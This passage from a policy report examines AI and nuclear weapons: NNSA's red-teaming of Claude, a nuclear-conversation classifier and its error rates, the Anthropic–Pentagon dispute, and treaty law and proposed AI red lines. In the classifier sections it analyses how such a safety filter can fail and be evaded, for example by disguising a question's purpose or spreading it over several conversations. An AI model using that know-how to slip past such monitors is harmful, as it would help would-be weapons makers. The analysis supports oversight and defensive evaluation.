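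It does weaken the assumption that a classified network is safe because skilled people have already checked it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that month that Mythos was "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, foreign intelligence services can use other models for the same work. Weapons laboratories can also use them to find and fix their own flaws first, which is especially urgent for a laboratory that has put decades of test results into one portable file.

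## Using classified knowledge to test and filter public models

Weapons laboratories try to keep their secrets out of public AI models, but they can also use those secrets to make the models safer. Someone who knows how nuclear weapons work can tell whether a chatbot's answer would help to build one. The best-documented example is NNSA's work with Anthropic on Anthropic's Claude models, which began with secret tests in April 2024 and led to a filter that the company runs on public conversations.

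### Testing Claude on a Top Secret system

NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they started with Claude 3 Sonnet and could also test its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under a pilot program running until February 2025. Anthropic says it was the first frontier model developer to have a model evaluated with NNSA in a Top Secret environment. The work had been under way for six months when President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies, in an October 2024 memorandum, to run classified safety tests of AI.

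Anthropic did not publish what the testers found, so the public doesn't know whether Claude passed or what would have counted as failing. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing.

Anthropic could have written its own questions about nuclear weapons, but it would have struggled to grade the answers, because a chatbot can describe a weapon confidently and still get an essential detail wrong. Someone without classified knowledge might be alarmed by a long, useless answer and overlook a short, correct one.

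The questions are sensitive too, because an expert who knows where would-be bomb makers usually fail will ask about that step, and anyone who reads the list can then guess where the difficulty lies. Running Claude on a government system lets NNSA ask such questions without showing them to Anthropic. Sharing the results is harder, because telling Anthropic that a particular answer was correct would confirm a secret, which the rules on Restricted Data forbid.

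The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from the industry body for frontier AI companies, describes the same problem from the companies' side. Without realistic information about threats, a developer can't easily work out how its model might cause harm, design a test for that harm, or decide how much ability is too much.

### From secret knowledge to a filter

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. The two organizations built it in five steps:

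1. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic generated a set of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, using examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
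4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. It announced this in August 2025.

Because the prompts were invented, NNSA did not have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations with a nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic says that this exchange between a company and a security agency was harder than the technical work.

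The list of indicators makes the method possible but probably also limits it, because NNSA would have had to leave out any indicator that gave away a secret. If the clearest sign of a serious bomb maker is a question about a classified fact, Anthropic can't train its classifier to look for that question. The classifier may therefore be weakest on the most sensitive subjects, and only someone with a clearance could find out how much is missing.

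### What the test scores show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. Because the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, all its errors were worrying prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts, and those misses came to 3.8% of all prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

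0.052 × p = 0.038, so p ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were worrying. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share was between 71% and 75%.

The numbers of prompts have to be whole, which narrows things further. The smallest test with more than 300 prompts that fits all three percentages would have had 312 to 319 prompts, with 12 misses and between 79 and 90 harmless prompts. This is one combination that fits:

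| | Labeled worrying | Labeled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| All prompts | 219 | 96 | 315 |

Classifying all 84 harmless prompts correctly is a good result, but by the usual 95% standard, the classifier's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or one harmless conversation in 29. If the true rate were x, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 84 independent prompts would be (1 − x)⁸⁴, which falls to 5% when x is about 3.5%.

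A rate like that would matter a great deal, because nearly all users' conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 is worrying (an invented figure, since nobody has published the real one). Among a million nuclear conversations, the classifier would catch 95 of the 100 worrying ones. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, it would also flag about 35,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct. At 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones, and about one flag in 12 would be correct. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false positive.

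The 96.2% accuracy figure got the most attention, but it is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on this test. One that flagged nothing would miss every bomb maker in the example's million conversations and still be 99.99% accurate.

The detection rate is more informative but easy to misread. The classifier missed 12 of 231 prompts (5.2%), so the true miss rate for prompts of this kind could be from about 3% to 9%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier labeled harmful, and later corrected this.

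Anthropic says that the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but a real bomb maker trying to avoid detection would presumably hide the purpose of a question or spread it over several conversations. The cycle of testing and refinement could also have inflated the scores, because a classifier does better on prompts that its developers have already used to improve it. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the final scores came from new prompts. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, which seems right.

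### Real conversations

The classifier raised false alarms once it ran on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarizes many flagged conversations together, which made the link to current events obvious.

A company can tolerate a moderate false-positive rate in its first filter if this inexpensive second check removes most of the errors before a person reads the flagged conversations. The second check does not catch worrying conversations that the first filter missed.

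Anthropic also reports one success, in which the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some of the company's own red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers didn't write the prompts with the classifier in mind. But they weren't trying to evade it either. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations. A miss rate would be hard to measure, because someone would have to find the worrying conversations among all those the classifier had passed.

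### Whether nuclear knowledge is the right thing to filter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She is criticizing the company's general priorities, but a nuclear classifier is clearly aimed at catastrophic risk. Anthropic justifies it by arguing that worrying nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are very high. That is a good reason to have a filter if it works and has few drawbacks.

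Another objection is technical. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic trained Claude without access to weapons secrets. If NNSA's testers got no dangerous answers, Claude may simply have lacked the knowledge to produce them. Testers could then learn little about whether its guardrails would hold if it had that knowledge, and a filter on a model without dangerous knowledge protects very little.

The objection has some force for the models NNSA tested in 2024, but less for later ones. Models can combine public facts into something the government considers secret, and they get better at this as their reasoning improves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so a clean result for it would reveal almost nothing about the Claude models of late 2026. NNSA would have to repeat the tests on each new model, and both sides would have to keep cooperating for years.

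The Frontier Model Forum questions the focus on weapons knowledge. In 2025 it held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts on AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might help malicious people. They considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility. The Forum thinks the main obstacle for a would-be bomb maker is getting the material rather than learning what to do with it. It suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on the weapons knowledge in AI models.

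AI could still help an attacker get past that security. The experts identified three abilities that might matter: piecing together public information about a site, planning an attack, and deceiving the staff. Nuclear operators have long published a lot about their sites, which was less risky when an attacker had to request documents and read them one by one. The Forum therefore suggests limiting sensitive public information as well as adding safeguards to models.

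This argument is persuasive when applied to terrorists and other small groups, which have no way of making weapons material. It is much weaker for a government that already has the material or can produce it, because knowledge could save that government years of work. The Forum did not consider that case because it set out to study malicious users and civilian nuclear sites. Anyone designing an international ban would have to consider it.

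The Forum also acknowledges that its approach has a practical advantage, since studying theft and sabotage does not require highly classified information about weapons. That convenience is not evidence that theft and sabotage pose a greater risk. The work still involves some secrecy, because the Forum notes that the weak points of nuclear facilities are often secret too.

Anthropic's policy has moved away from nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the company had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that determined when a model needed stronger protections. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Weapons development appears in one other place, as an example of a field in which AI might automate the work of top research teams, but for now the company tests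 that ability only on AI research. Anthropic's (2026) public summaries for two models released that autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, report chemical and biological testing but no nuclear testing. The change is consistent with the Forum's argument, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. It does not mean that the company has switched off the classifier.

### The order to stop using Claude

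NNSA's work with Anthropic ran into trouble in February 2026 because of an unrelated dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic was renegotiating a contract and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" the same day, though Liang dates the designation to March 4. The designation prevents the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

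Accounts differ on how long agencies had to phase out Anthropic's products. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that they had six months. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that only the Pentagon got six months and most other agencies had to stop immediately. The difference matters for the nuclear tests because NNSA is part of the Energy Department and, by PBS's account, would have had to stop immediately.

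An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That wording could include safety testing. The review also affected ordinary work at the laboratories. Before the dispute, Livermore had been making Claude available to about 10,000 staff for research on subjects including nuclear deterrence (Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*).

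The dispute then went to court, with mixed results for Anthropic. A federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26 and found in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech about AI safety. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (ABC News (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge argued that the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

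Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Winning the case would remove the designation, but it would not require any agency to work with the company again.

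Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing stopped, continued or resumed. The government used Mythos to look for flaws in its own classified systems in the first half of 2026, so it had not ended all classified work with Anthropic's models. But that test was about hacking, so it shows only that agencies could find a way to work with the company when they wanted to.

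The dispute threatens the classifier less than it threatens the testing. Anthropic runs the classifier and already has the list of indicators, so it can keep filtering conversations without the government's help. Without NNSA, though, Anthropic can't learn about new warning signs or have experts check how well the classifier works with a much stronger model. The filter would gradually become outdated, and Anthropic would have no reliable way to tell by how much.

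### What a ban would require of its testers

Enforcing a rule that public models must not help with nuclear weapons requires testers who can recognize a correct answer. A ban would therefore have to exempt testers, letting them hold the knowledge that it keeps out of public models. Hardly anyone outside the governments with nuclear weapons has that knowledge. Those governments also have weapons laboratories, and they may want models of their own that the ban would restrict.

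The arrangement worked for Claude because NNSA and Anthropic were in the same country and, until 2026, on good terms. It would be much harder across borders. A Chinese company would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to NNSA, and NNSA would not send its questions to China. Each nuclear-armed state could test its own companies' models, but other countries would then have to accept the results without seeing the questions or the answers.

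NNSA's risk indicators offer a partial solution. The agency's experts keep classified details secret and share a less sensitive list, which companies in other countries could use to build their own filters. Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. A government that received such a list would still have to trust that the experts had not left out something important, either to protect a secret or to keep an advantage.

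The method would not suit the laboratories' own models, because the classifier would flag much of their ordinary work. NNSA could test whether these models contain weapons knowledge, but it would want them to answer weapons questions correctly.

In the dispute over Claude, safety testing was no longer assured once the government treated it as one more use of a supplier's product. A ban should include a provision to prevent this. The treaty could require each government to keep testing the frontier models developed in its country, whether or not it buys them, under agreements separate from any military supply contract.

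## What existing law and proposed AI red lines say about helping to make weapons

Several treaties forbid governments from helping others make weapons of mass destruction, and their wording is broad enough to include help from an AI model. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons bind nearly every country and also forbid those countries from making the weapons themselves. For nuclear weapons, the law depends on who is helping whom, and no treaty the United States has joined forbids it from building a model to design its own warheads.

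### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides countries into nuclear-weapon states and all others. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, but the treaty's definition puts them in the second group.

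Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". They also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce any other state to make or acquire such weapons. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and not to seek or receive help in making them.

The treaty's phrase "in any way" is broad enough to cover AI. If the United States gave Germany a model trained on weapons data to help it build a bomb, both countries would break the treaty. Renting Germany access through a cloud for the same purpose would also break it. Open-weight models are a harder case because a company that publishes weights for anyone to download has not chosen a recipient, and the treaty binds the company's government rather than the company. Because the treaty doesn't define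 "assist", lawyers could argue about whether a government that knowingly allowed the release had assisted a country that used the model.

Article I also has no explicit rule against assistance from countries other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. If Canada gave another country an AI model for designing nuclear weapons, the recipient would violate Article II, but Canada would not clearly violate the treaty. Article III restricts Canada's exports of nuclear material and equipment, but not of knowledge. The ban on assistance covers only help to states, so it doesn't apply to helping a terrorist group.

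The most important gap for the weapons laboratories is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a nuclear-weapon state to develop its own weapons. Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not limit the number or quality of weapons in the meantime. A critic could argue that a government using AI to design new warheads in months is not acting in good faith, and NNSA's talk of weapons beyond those the government has formally planned would support the argument. But the nuclear-weapon states have modernized their arsenals under Article VI for decades, and an AI model would hardly change their answer to critics.

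Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, including the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information. A ban on models with "nuclear knowledge" would conflict with it by covering models that help engineers design power reactors. Some knowledge, such as how to enrich uranium, is useful for both reactors and bombs, so a ban would have to define weapons knowledge narrowly, even though this would leave out some information useful for making bombs.

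### How the United States and Britain share designs

Nuclear-weapon states may also help each other. The United States and Britain have shared weapon designs under an agreement they signed in 1958, ten years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the original text, published by the United Nations, each government agrees to share classified information on atomic weapons when it decides that the other needs the information to improve its ability to design and make them.

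The two governments amended the agreement in July 2024 but kept this promise almost unchanged. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) provides for sharing what is "necessary to improve the recipient Party's atomic weapon design, development or fabrication capability". It also removes the end date from the part on materials and equipment, which the governments had renewed about every ten years.

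The British government argues in the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* that the agreement is consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them. Azernews reported that the US State Department also considers it lawful. Seven members of the British Parliament disagreed and asked for a debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer* argues that the United States breaks Article I by supplying key components, and also mentions the fire control system for the missiles on British submarines.

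The governments have the better argument on sharing information. Article I forbids the transfer of weapons and explosive devices, and a design is neither. It forbids assistance only to states outside the five nuclear-weapon states. The Monitor's argument is about hardware and depends on treating a component as a weapon. Critics might have a stronger argument under Article VI, since two countries that make their weapons cooperation permanent do not seem to expect disarmament soon.

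The agreement doesn't mention AI but would easily cover it. It applies to "Atomic Information", which includes everything the United States designates as Restricted Data. If a model's weights reveal such data, the US government could send the weights to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment after deciding that they would improve British weapon design. Britain could not give the model to France without American permission. If British scientists used the model to invent something, the United States would generally get a free license to use the invention for government and defense purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require either country to report the transfer.

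A ban on any state helping another with nuclear weapons would therefore outlaw some cooperation that the two governments have treated as lawful for more than 60 years. Both would probably demand an exception before joining.

### Wider nuclear rules

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) bans members from ever developing, producing or possessing nuclear weapons, or assisting "anyone" to do so. The ban covers help with stockpile stewardship, because keeping a country's weapons reliable helps it to possess them. Article 5 also requires members to prevent violations by people under their jurisdiction, with criminal penalties if necessary. As a member, Ireland, for example, would have to stop an Irish company from selling Los Alamos a model for warhead work.

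The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, and 74 states had ratified it by September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and most of their allies have also stayed out, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to destroy its weapons and close or convert the facilities behind them, so the treaty doesn't need a separate clause on AI models at weapons laboratories, but the states with such laboratories have refused to join.

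The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every UN member, including all the nuclear-armed states. The Council adopted it mainly to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It bars governments from supporting any "non-State actor" that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to make assisting one a crime. That would cover a company that knowingly let a terrorist group use its model to design a bomb, but probably not one whose chatbot gave the same help without anyone at the company noticing, since criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know something about the crime.

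The resolution also requires governments to secure "related materials" and control their export. These include technology that could be used to design such weapons, but only if it is on a national control list or covered by an existing treaty or arrangement. A government that listed the weights of weapons-trained models would have to account for them and guard them. If it didn't list them, it is unclear whether it would have to do so.

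The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The contractors that run Los Alamos act under US authority, and so does OpenAI when it works for them. The resolution therefore already exempts anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, whatever the purpose of their work.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, would ban nuclear explosions but would not limit computer simulations of them, with or without AI.

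The table applies these rules to five cases.

| Case | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Resolution 1540 | Nuclear ban treaty, if the helper's country were a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States trains a model to design its own warheads | Not forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| The United States sends the model to Britain | Not forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| The United States sends it to Germany for weapons work | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
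| Canada sends a similar model to Germany for weapons work | Forbidden for Germany, unclear for Canada | Not covered | Forbidden |
| A company knowingly helps terrorists to design a bomb | Not covered | Governments must outlaw it | Governments must prevent it |

### Chemical and biological weapons

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons for all members, with no exemption for a privileged group. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced in FAS's *Article I*, members may never develop or possess chemical weapons, or assist "anyone" to do so. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar rules and 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. A member that trained a model to design chemical weapons for its own army would be breaking the law once the work amounted to developing a weapon.

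Governments may still work with dangerous chemicals for defense. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions, published by the OPCW, the organization that enforces it, treat a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on the chemical's toxicity, and law enforcement. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the limit on types and quantities keeps governments from abusing the exception for permitted purposes. For example, a hundred tonnes of nerve agent is far more than an army could plausibly need to test gas masks.

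For the chemicals of greatest concern, which the convention lists in Schedule 1, the limits are exact. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets them out:

- A country may use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection.
- It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.
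- It must normally make them at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters.
- A second site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it.

The country must declare the single facility to the OPCW and open it to inspection. If the facility is new, the country must declare it at least 180 days before it starts work.

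These limits cover chemicals but not knowledge. A defense laboratory might train a model to predict how poisonous new chemicals would be, so that doctors could prepare antidotes. The purpose is protective, but the same predictions could help an attacker choose a chemical. Nothing about the model corresponds to the one-tonne limit, because one copy of the weights can answer as many questions as a hundred, given enough computers. An AI rule that borrowed the convention's permitted purposes would therefore need some other objective test.

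Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention permits biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it sets no amounts. The convention has no inspectors and does not list research among the prohibited activities. A government could train a model on dangerous viruses and truthfully describe the work as vaccine research. A country that doubted this could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused government might have a veto.

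A new ban covering all weapons of mass destruction would therefore change existing law by very different degrees depending on the type of weapon. For chemical and biological weapons, it would mainly add duties for AI companies and a way to check purposes. For nuclear weapons, a ban without a state exemption would forbid something that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits governments to do.

### The AI red lines

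AI researchers and campaigners have proposed international "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI for. The two best-known proposals both include help with weapons of mass destruction, and neither exempts governments. This looks more like an omission than a decision to outlaw the laboratories' work.

The stricter wording is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. It would forbid AI systems to breach the conventions on chemical and biological weapons or to "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. "Actors" would normally include governments. Read literally, the rule forbids a model that makes a Livermore physicist much better at designing warheads. It does not clearly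 forbid one that helps a factory make warhead parts or an engineer assess old ones, because it mentions only design.

The enforcement plan seems designed for companies. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. A weapons laboratory doesn't sell its models abroad, so losing market access would put pressure on it only through its country's companies. Developers would also have to show convincingly that their models will not cross the red lines, which a laboratory can't do if its model is supposed to help design weapons.

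The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR.AI. This does not show that the officials support limits on China's own weapons laboratory, since it is not clear that anyone mentioned the laboratory.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but its examples include a ban on deploying "AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". That wording covers more than design and omits the word "substantially", but it applies only to deployment. A government could argue that a model used by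 a few dozen physicists on a closed network is still in development.

Other parts of the campaign's material suggest that the ban would apply to governments. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances" and proposes an international body to check AI systems "from any company or country". Two of its other examples, on nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons, are plainly meant for governments. Yet the signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which supplied o3 to Los Alamos. The campaign warns that its signatories might not agree with every example, and this may be true of Pachocki. People can also easily support a general rule against AI help with weapons while assuming that it doesn't apply to their own government.

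Some supporters of red lines expect governments to try to avoid them. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss how to define and enforce the limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists "national security exemptions" among the obstacles they raised. The participants were discussing the loss of human control over AI, and feared that governments and companies would cite competition with China to avoid restrictions. A weapons laboratory could make the same argument, which officials already use to justify faster warhead design.

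Nuclear specialists have not settled the matter either. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, published after a conference of more than 100 experts. The principles require AI to strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons, humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and companies to assess new models before releasing them. They also require nuclear research to become "more proliferation-resistant", which would be a good reason to guard a laboratory's model closely. They do not cover whether a laboratory may build such a model. The omission is surprising for a conference on AI and nuclear weapons, though a principle on the subject might have lost the document its support in nuclear-armed states.

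Governments have agreed on much less. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit, but it does not mention any agreed text. Both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

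The UN also has a group of government experts working on autonomous weapons. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support in the group for a two-tier rule, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. These talks are about weapons that contain AI, not AI that helps to make weapons, but they show that many governments will at least discuss limits on their own armed forces.

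### Defense exclusions in AI law

The binding laws on AI deliberately exclude weapons laboratories. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments also need not apply the convention to other work that protects their national security, although that work must still comply with international law. A model for designing warheads would come under the defence exclusion, which has no conditions.

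Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If the military branch of France's atomic energy commission trained a model only for work on French warheads, the Act would not apply to it. A system also supplied for civilian purposes remains under the Act, so a laboratory that used one system for both warheads and cancer research could not rely on the exclusion for both uses.

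Both exclusions are understandable, because EU members have kept national security largely under their own control and would probably have rejected a general AI law that gave regulators access to their weapons programs. The introduction to the AI Act justifies the military exclusion partly by saying that public international law is a better framework for military AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main treaty in that framework for a nuclear-weapon state's own warheads, and it leaves the state free to improve them with any tool.

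## Choosing how a ban should treat weapons-laboratory models

A one-sentence ban on any AI system helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction would leave open what counts as help, whether "anyone" includes governments, and whether keeping an old warhead safe counts as making a weapon. It makes sense to settle these points in that order, because a rule about what a model contains affects different people from a rule about what someone does with it.

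### What the rule forbids

A ban can forbid holding weapons knowledge in a model, using the model to help with weapons work, or passing the knowledge on. Suppose Los Alamos trains a model on its test archive. If the ban forbids holding, the laboratory breaks it as soon as the weights contain weapons knowledge, even if nobody asks the model a question. If the ban forbids helping, the laboratory breaks it when a physicist uses an answer to work on a warhead. If the ban forbids only passing on, the laboratory may hold the knowledge and use the model for weapons work, as long as no other country or private person gets the weights, access to the model, or its answers.

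Holding is the easiest of these to test for, because an examiner can question the model. But a rule against holding also covers defensive tools, such as a model that traces bomb debris, and it doesn't cover retrieval unless the drafter defines "model" to include the files the model can search.

National rules more often target conduct than capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer, including the European Union. It reports that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, which means enforcement has to wait for harm. Waiting would work especially badly at a weapons laboratory, where a model's help would be secret and the first visible result may be a finished warhead.

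The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* separates "AI uses" from "AI behaviors" and treats help with weapons of mass destruction as a behavior, meaning something the system can do. But its example forbids "deployment", which is something people do. The rule could therefore prohibit a laboratory from having a capable model at all, or only from putting one into service.

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which banned "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices" (quoted in Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024, *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T*). The negotiators meant simulations, not language models. An AI agent that sets up and runs a weapon simulation would still fall under "using", but a chatbot that only explains a design simulates nothing, so a new treaty would need to mention it separately.

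### Who is bound

Company policies are a poor substitute for a treaty because companies can reverse them. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI all banned military use of their models at first but later dropped the restriction. A treaty would bind governments, which would then have to control the companies. It should explicitly mention contractors, since companies and universities run the American weapons laboratories and could otherwise claim to be neither states nor ordinary private users.

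The greatest doubt is whether states with weapons laboratories would join. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that no international agreement on AI is possible without the leaders of the major nuclear powers, and that each additional participant makes agreement harder. He also warns that states propose limits that suit themselves. In conventional arms talks, China suggested thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. In AI talks, a country with one weapons laboratory might propose a limit of one site per country, knowing that the United States has three.

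The *Global Call* replies that "middle powers" and campaigners produced binding treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest military powers. They did, but a similar AI treaty would probably not affect any model trained on a nuclear test archive, because the states with those archives would not join.

Recent diplomacy has barely addressed weapons-laboratory models. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The United States did not attend a three-day UN meeting on military AI that year (Arms Control Association, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions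 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him on launching military operations but reports nothing about designing weapons.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments might agree more easily on AI in the nuclear field than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Biological weapons are a sensible place to start because nearly every state has already renounced them, but such a ban would leave the harder nuclear question unresolved.

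### Which purposes count

Knowledge of nuclear weapons helps people design new ones and keep old ones working. It also helps them prevent accidents, take warheads apart, trace debris, check whether other states keep their promises, and test public chatbots. A treaty could allow all, some or none of these purposes.

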